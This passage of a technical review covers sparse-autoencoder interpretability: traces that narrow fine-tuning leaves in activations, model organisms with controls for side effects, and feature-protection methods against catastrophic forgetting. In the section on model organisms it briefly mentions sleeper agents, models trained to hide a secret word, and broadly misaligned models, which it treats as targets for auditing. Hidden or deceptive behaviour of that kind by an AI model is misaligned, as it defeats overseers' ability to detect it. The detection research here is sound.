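A dictionary can have low reconstruction error and still be untrustworthy. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries for fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error on average than dictionaries for base models, but their latents were far worse at detecting machine-written text. Chopra's flip test is less exposed to this problem than the latent cosines are, because the nudged activations stay close to those the dictionary was trained on. But the test misses anything the fine-tuned model does that nudging along one direction at a time can't reproduce.

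### Traces of the training topic

Chopra's first step removes the average difference between the models, including any change that is the same on every token. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues studied this kind of change in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, took the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, and averaged it over the texts. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a feature that served only the new task should not have activated.

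They then interpreted the average difference by steering the model with it and by using Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records which words the model predicts. They tested 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad advice, to hide a secret word or to express a preference for cats.

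The topic of the training was easy to identify. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the most likely word was "Culinary". Depending on the kind of model, between 20% and 80% of the 20 most likely words related to the training. When the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks. A GPT-5 agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent that had only the models' answers identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

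Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning document concerns the same topic, so the model can reduce its loss by encoding that topic all the time. As a simplified example, suppose a model sets the strength of a cake feature to wc + b, where c is 1 for texts about cakes and 0 for other texts, and w and b start at zero. If every training text is about cakes and the best strength for them is 1, gradient descent changes w and b by equal amounts and stops when each is 0.5. A text about football then activates the cake feature at half strength. If some training texts are about other things and need a strength of 0, only w = 1 and b = 0 fits all of them.

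To test the idea, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's value. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models. On ordinary pretraining text, it lowered the loss in a Qwen model and a Llama model, so the trace had been making their predictions worse. In a Gemma model, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing activations along other directions had a similar effect.

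The trace helps the model predict the documents it was trained on, but only because they all share a topic. A removal test that used only those documents would make the trace look like a useful addition. A better test would remove the trace and then check whether the model still knows the new facts, by mixing questions about them with questions on other subjects.

### What mixing in other data does

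Adding unrelated texts weakened the trace, as the simple calculation suggests it should. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 pretraining documents. Adding just 4,000 weakened the trace considerably. With 80,000, steering had almost no more effect than in a model without a trace, although some relevant words still appeared in the Qwen model.

Mixing in other data can also weaken what the model learns. In the Llama model, adding 4,000 documents reduced the trace to its baseline, but the model also believed the false facts less, so this result doesn't show whether the trace was a side effect or a useful feature. The evidence is clearer for models trained on bad advice. Adding unrelated conversations weakened their traces, but the models remained broadly misaligned, and the subject of the bad advice affected the misalignment far more than the mixing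 did. Much of the trace was therefore unnecessary for the misalignment.

Data added to the training can have side effects of its own. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to let a patient's sex, age or race influence its answers to medical questions. In all six pairs of training methods they compared, adding chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. With one chat data set, 11.1% of the reasoning texts contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. A researcher looking for the effects of the medical training might well find a stronger feature for bulleted lists that came from the chat data.

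### Why narrow models are poor test cases

To test a comparison method, researchers often use a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known change. Examples include the sleeper agents in the stage-wise diffing experiments and the ten models in the Delta-Crosscoder experiments. If narrow training leaves a strong trace on every text, the change is too easy to find. A method may succeed by detecting this trace rather than the features that produce the behaviour, and may then fail on a model with more varied training.

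Minder, Slocum and colleagues found no clear trace of this kind when they compared three base models with their chat versions. Models adapted to a broader subject, such as interpreting medical or satellite images, had weak traces. They also compared a base model with a chat model that had then been trained on false facts, so the difference between the two included all of the chat training. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before, so a small amount of narrow training at the end had left a clearer trace than all of the chat training.

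In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects how easily interpretability methods can detect the same behaviour. They built 61 models with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks still varied greatly in how easy they were to detect. Quirks worked into the data for a normal stage of post-training were often harder to detect than quirks added afterwards, and quirks learned from another model's answers were usually much harder.

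If two models behave alike but only one has a readable trace, the behaviour can't require the trace, and the difference must come from the training method. However, Szablewski and colleagues found that the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the model and the interpretability technique, so no simple correction would make results from narrow models apply to other models. They also found little valid signal with sparse autoencoders and left them out of their main results.

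Narrow training doesn't always leave a trace. Wang and colleagues scored models on a scale where 1 means that Patchscope reveals nothing relevant. Models trained on invented baking documents scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the medical models scored at least 0.989 without any added chat data. This is possibly because a quarter of the medical training examples left out the patient characteristic and required the ordinary answer, which would penalise a constant bias, as in the simple calculation. But the medical models also trained only on short answers, which might also explain the difference.

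### Controls for side effects

| Control | What it can identify | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Train the old model for equally long on old or neutral data | changes that any further training would cause | Szablewski and colleagues come closest, by comparing some models with a sibling instead of their ancestor |
| Repeat the training with several seeds | changes that depend on chance | Szablewski and colleagues, with three orderings of the baking data |
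| Mix other data into the new task | changes that depend on every example sharing a topic | Minder, Slocum and colleagues; Szablewski and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Remove the change and test the model | changes that the new task doesn't need | Minder, Slocum and colleagues |

Chopra used none of these controls and reported results from a single seed. For the GSM8K model, the first control would mean training another copy of Gemma on 2,000 ordinary conversations in the same format. If the five collateral latents flipped just as often in that copy, learning maths would not explain the flips. Further training on the original data, the harder control suggested for Delta-Crosscoder, would also be useful.

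Repeating the training can expose changes that depend on the order of the examples, but it can miss side effects that occur in every run. In the simple calculation, for example, b ends at 0.5 every time. A feature that appears with every seed may therefore still do nothing for the task.

The most direct test is to remove the changes, but it is only reliable if enough is removed. For the GSM8K model, a researcher could hold the five latents at their values in the original model while the fine-tuned model solves new problems, then do the same with five random latents for comparison. If accuracy stayed the same, the changes would probably be side effects, unless other features had compensated. Minder, Slocum and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed the trace's directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. A substantial trace still formed, and only one of the three models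 became harder for the agent to read. Fine-tuning had apparently encoded the topic in other ways.

Wang and colleagues used a cruder check that doesn't require choosing features. They moved the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the original ones. In a model biased by patients' age, undoing a fifth of the change left the biased answers as frequent as before, and moving the weights further back restored much of the medical accuracy lost in training. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the weights more than was necessary to produce the behaviour. But the procedure shrinks every change by the same proportion, so it can't identify which changes are necessary.

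## Does protecting the identified features prevent forgetting?

Researchers can try to prevent a change during training instead of undoing it afterward. If a dictionary has correctly identified the features that earlier tasks rely on, holding those features steady during later training should preserve performance on those tasks while still letting the network learn the new one. Three methods from 2026 use sparse autoencoders this way, two in language models and one in image classifiers.

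Studies of such methods usually report two measures. Suppose a network learns T tasks in sequence, and let a(i, j) be its score on task j after it has learned task i. Average accuracy is the mean score at the end of the sequence:

AA = [a(T, 1) + a(T, 2) + … + a(T, T)] / T

Backward transfer is the average change in the scores on earlier tasks since the network learned them:

BWT = [(a(T, 1) − a(1, 1)) + … + (a(T, T−1) − a(T−1, T−1))] / (T − 1)

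If a network scores 80%, 70% and 60% on three tasks just after learning each one, and 71%, 67% and 60% at the end, its average accuracy is 66% and its backward transfer is −6 points. A network that learned nothing would have a backward transfer of about zero, so any reduction in new learning has to be measured separately. Plasticity, the average score just after learning each task, is 70% in this example.

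### Protecting latents in language models

Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, use a frozen dictionary trained on the original model's activations. One variant of their method keeps no data from old tasks:

1. Run the new task's examples through the original model and record each latent's average activity, scaled so that the highest value is 1.
2. Raise the scores of latents whose decoder vectors are similar to those of active latents. This gives each latent a mask value m between 0 and 1.
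3. During training, measure each latent's drift d, the average absolute difference between its activity in the current model and in the original model on the same text.
4. Add weighted versions of two penalties to the task's ordinary loss, each averaged over all the latents:

protect = average of (1 − m) × max(0, d − ε)²

guide = average of max(0, ε′m − d)²

The protect term penalises latents outside the mask if they drift by more than a budget ε. The guide term penalises latents inside the mask if they drift too little, which rules out changing nothing as a solution.

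This variant stores a mask for each task but uses it only while the model learns that task. It never identifies the features that earlier tasks used. If an old task and a new one share a feature, the new task's mask leaves that feature free to change. In the feature-reader model, this is the worst case when the two tasks use the feature in opposite ways.

The other variant stores the model's hidden states on 200 training sequences from each old task. During training on a new task, it compares the model's current states on those sequences with the stored ones and penalises any latent whose encoder value, before thresholding, has moved by more than one standard deviation. The penalty applies to all 16,384 latents in a layer with 3,584 dimensions, and fixing every encoder value would normally fix the entire activation. The variant therefore preserves the model's activations on old inputs as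 a whole rather than protecting selected features.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAE-FD*, come closer to protecting selected features. Their method trains a dictionary of 32,768 latents on the output of the last layer's feed-forward block, then freezes it. After each task, it saves that block's activations on 200 training examples. During later tasks, it runs the saved examples through the current model and encodes both the old and the new activations. If u and u′ are the old and new lists of encoder values, the added loss is

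1 − cos(u, u′) + average of (u′ᵢ − uᵢ)² over the latents that were active before

The cosine term limits changes in the direction of the whole code, and the squared term limits changes in the strength of each active latent. This loss is weighted automatically, with a target of about 15% of the total loss. The cosine term also includes inactive latents, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as unconstrained. A latent can be active on an old example without affecting the model's answer, so the method may protect features the model never used for the old task.

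Keeping encoder values steady on old inputs counters fading. New features that are inactive on those inputs can still overlap with the old ones, but Masip and colleagues consider this overlap harmless to the old task.

### Retention and the cost to new learning

Ning and colleagues compared the methods on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes Chinese stance detection, Python code completion and German text simplification. The table gives results for Gemma-2 9B in percent, averaged over three runs. Their backward transfer is averaged over all eight tasks, including the last, whose change is always zero, so it is seven-eighths of the value defined above.

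| Method | Kept from each old task | Average accuracy | Backward transfer | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | nothing | 37.9 | −18.5 | 56.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | weights and their importance, 6.5 GB | 52.4 | −6.0 | 58.4 |
| Feature mask | mask, 197 KB | 53.9 | −4.1 | 58.0 |
| Replay | 10% of the examples | 54.2 | −3.6 | 57.6 |
| Stored hidden states | 200 sequences, 1.4 GB | 55.9 | −1.2 | 57.0 |
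| SAE-FD | 200 sequences, 1.4 GB | 56.5 | −2.5 | 59.1 |
| O-LoRA | separate added weights, 0.45 GB | 62.7 | −2.1 | 64.8 |

All three dictionary methods reduced forgetting without lowering plasticity. But the mask beat elastic weight consolidation in average accuracy by only about one standard deviation, and the best method was O-LoRA, which uses no dictionary and gives each task its own added weights.

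The mask looks less protective in Llama-3.1-8B. Backward transfer with the mask was −4.5 points, compared with −5.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and −1.4 for elastic weight consolidation. The mask still gave a higher average accuracy than elastic weight consolidation (57.5% against 56.4%) because the model initially learned the tasks better (a plasticity of 62.0% against 57.8%). Storing hidden states worked well in this model too, with a backward transfer of −1.1 points and a plasticity of 61.3%.

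On a sequence of ten biomedical tasks, Gemma reached 62.0% with stored hidden states and 51.9% with SAE-FD. Two tasks account for about 85% of that gap, so it is weak evidence of how the methods compare in general.

Zhang and colleagues tested SAE-FD on TRACE with three other models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, they report an average accuracy of 52.7% and a backward transfer of −0.46 points, compared with 50.4% and −0.70 for GORP, the strongest published method in their comparison. However, the GORP model trained for one pass through each task's data, while the SAE-FD model trained for three to seven. A comparison they ran themselves on Vicuna-7B is more reliable. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average score fell from 53.7% just after learning to 40.2%. It fell from 53.1% to 49.7% with replay, and from 54.1% to 53.4% with SAE-FD. Training with SAE-FD took 1.85 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

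In the same experiment, SAE-FD had nothing to protect during the first task, so all three models should have learned it equally well, but they scored 51.0%, 51.6% and 47.4%. Differences of about four points on a single task can therefore come from noise alone.

### Protecting directions in an image classifier

The method that Faber and colleagues propose, SAGA, penalises changes in the activation itself. When a task ends, it trains a new sparse autoencoder on the network's activations for a buffer of stored images, usually 500. For each image, it then works out which small changes in the activation would most affect the latents that are active on that image. It keeps the r most influential directions, v₁ to vᵣ, with their strengths, σ₁ to σᵣ, and discards the autoencoder. If later training changes the image's activation by δ, the penalty is

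[σ₁²(v₁·δ)² + … + σᵣ²(vᵣ·δ)²] / r

In the three-neuron layer, suppose a stored image activates only one latent, whose encoder vector lies along A. Any change along A then incurs a penalty, but the network can add N to its activation for that image without a penalty. Another image that activates B would restrict changes along B. Faber and colleagues don't assume that the protected directions correspond to individual concepts.

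They combined this penalty with replay and kept a separate snapshot of the buffer from every task. A pretrained vision transformer learned ten tasks with a single output layer. Its final accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, was 76.0%, compared with 63.9% for the best of the standard methods they tested. It also led by 4.8 points on bird species (CUB-200) and by 3.2 points on artistic renditions of objects (ImageNet-R). The snapshots take extra memory that the standard methods didn't have.

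Faber and colleagues measure forgetting as the average drop from each task's peak accuracy, which is roughly backward transfer with the sign reversed. On CIFAR-100, SAGA's forgetting was 24.2 points, compared with 38.0 for the best standard method. If this average covers the first nine of the ten tasks, adding nine-tenths of it to the final accuracy gives the average peak accuracy. For SAGA, this is about 98%, so protection didn't prevent the pretrained network from learning.

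SAGA reduced learning much more in a ResNet-18 that started from random weights. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, it had the lowest forgetting, at 12.8 points, but much of this came from the network learning less in the first place. Its estimated peak accuracy was 40%, compared with 72% for ordinary replay and 55% with no protection.

### Would other directions have worked as well?

Any penalty on change keeps a network closer to its old state, so better retention supports the feature labels only if protecting arbitrary directions, raw neurons or randomly chosen features leads to more forgetting. Faber and colleagues tested this most directly, by replacing the autoencoder's directions with the same number of other directions. The table gives final accuracy in percent for the pretrained transformer.

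| Directions protected | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best standard method) | 68.9 | 58.4 | 63.9 |
| Random | 70.7 | 61.1 | 71.7 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 71.6 | 61.4 | 75.0 |
| Main directions used by the output layer | 67.3 | 56.7 | 77.3 |
| From the sparse autoencoder | 72.6 | 61.4 | 76.1 |

Random directions beat the best standard method on all three data sets, by about half to nine-tenths of the autoencoder's margin. The autoencoder's directions were clearly better than random ones on CIFAR-100, somewhat better on CUB-200 and no better on ImageNet-R. Even the CIFAR-100 result is ambiguous, because the autoencoder's directions differ from image to image, while the random ones were the same for every image in a snapshot. Shuffling the autoencoder's directions between images would show whether each image needs its own.

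The size of the dictionary made little difference either. In the ResNet-18, SAGA reached 28.5% on CIFAR-100 with 256 latents and 28.1% with 4,096. The layer has 512 dimensions, so the smaller dictionary has too few latents to separate features in superposition. The method therefore doesn't seem to require a separate latent for each feature.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAE-FD with matching the raw activations on the same stored examples, without a dictionary. In Vicuna, raw matching gave an average accuracy of 51.3% and a backward transfer of −0.96, compared with 53.5% and −0.69 for SAE-FD. Ordinary fine-tuning had a backward transfer of −15.4, so raw matching prevented about 98% as much forgetting as SAE-FD. The difference in backward transfer was larger in Mistral-7B, at −3.33 with raw matching and −1.47 with SAE-FD, although average accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The two methods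 also used different loss formulas, so the dictionary may not explain the whole difference.

An experiment with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, gave a similar result. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with a penalty on latents that became active on an image where they had been inactive before fine-tuning. They then tested it on four variants of ImageNet, such as one made of sketches. Average accuracy was 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 64.6% with their penalty, and 64.5% with a simple penalty on the squared length of the change in activation. Their penalty preserved 78% of the originally active latents and the simple one 67%, so keeping the extra latents made almost no difference to accuracy. They acknowledge that the gains over simple penalties are marginal.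 Their method did better on wildlife photographs that the original model classified poorly, scoring 38.1 against 34.7 on the harder test set.

Ning and colleagues instead selected the 5% of latents most relevant to each task and trained a linear classifier to tell from a latent's decoder vector which of two tasks it belonged to. The classifier scored 0.87 to 0.88 for latents but 0.50, which is chance, for neurons. They also estimated that protecting one task's neurons constrains other tasks' features 91% to 96% as strongly as it constrains that task's own features. For protecting latents, the estimate was 43% to 61%.

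These results suggest that latents are more task-specific than neurons, but the comparison isn't quite even because Ning and colleagues selected latents by their activity and neurons by an estimate of their effect on the loss. Random directions selected by activity would also tend to point towards a task's typical activations, so a classifier might separate those directions too.

Neither Ning and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested random features. Researchers could shuffle the mask's values among the latents, so that training would free the same number of latents, but chosen at random. If the model then remembered and learned equally well, the choice of latents would not matter. Researchers could also replace the whole dictionary with a random one. A trained dictionary may not do much better, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with frozen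 random components could match fully trained ones at isolating a named concept in a single latent.

### Features that the dictionary lacks

A frozen dictionary has no latent dedicated to a feature that a later task creates, such as N in the three-neuron layer. A penalty on the latents for A and B would therefore not stop a third task from erasing N. In a large dictionary, many latents would overlap with N, but each would capture only part of it. Holding all their encoder values steady can protect N, but only by holding the whole activation steady.

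The dictionary can also stop describing the network. Morelli and colleagues found that the share of variance their frozen dictionary failed to explain rose from 22% to 128% after ordinary fine-tuning, which is worse than if every activation were replaced with their average. With the simple penalty on change, it rose only to 23%. A frozen dictionary is therefore most reliable when something else has kept the network from changing much.

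Language models changed less in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who trained only small added matrices. Over the eight TRACE tasks, the unexplained share in Vicuna nearly doubled, from 5.4% to 9.7%, and it would include anything the tasks added outside the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues still take the result as a sign that the dictionary remains faithful. A dictionary can also fit poorly from the start. Ning and colleagues trained their own because the public ones for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explained only about 57% of the variance on their data.

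SAGA avoids this problem by training a new dictionary after every task, but latents in separately trained dictionaries may not correspond, so it can't follow a named feature from task to task. Researchers could instead freeze the old latents and, after each task, train a few new ones on what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. N could then have its own latent, and the latents for A and B would keep their decoder vectors.
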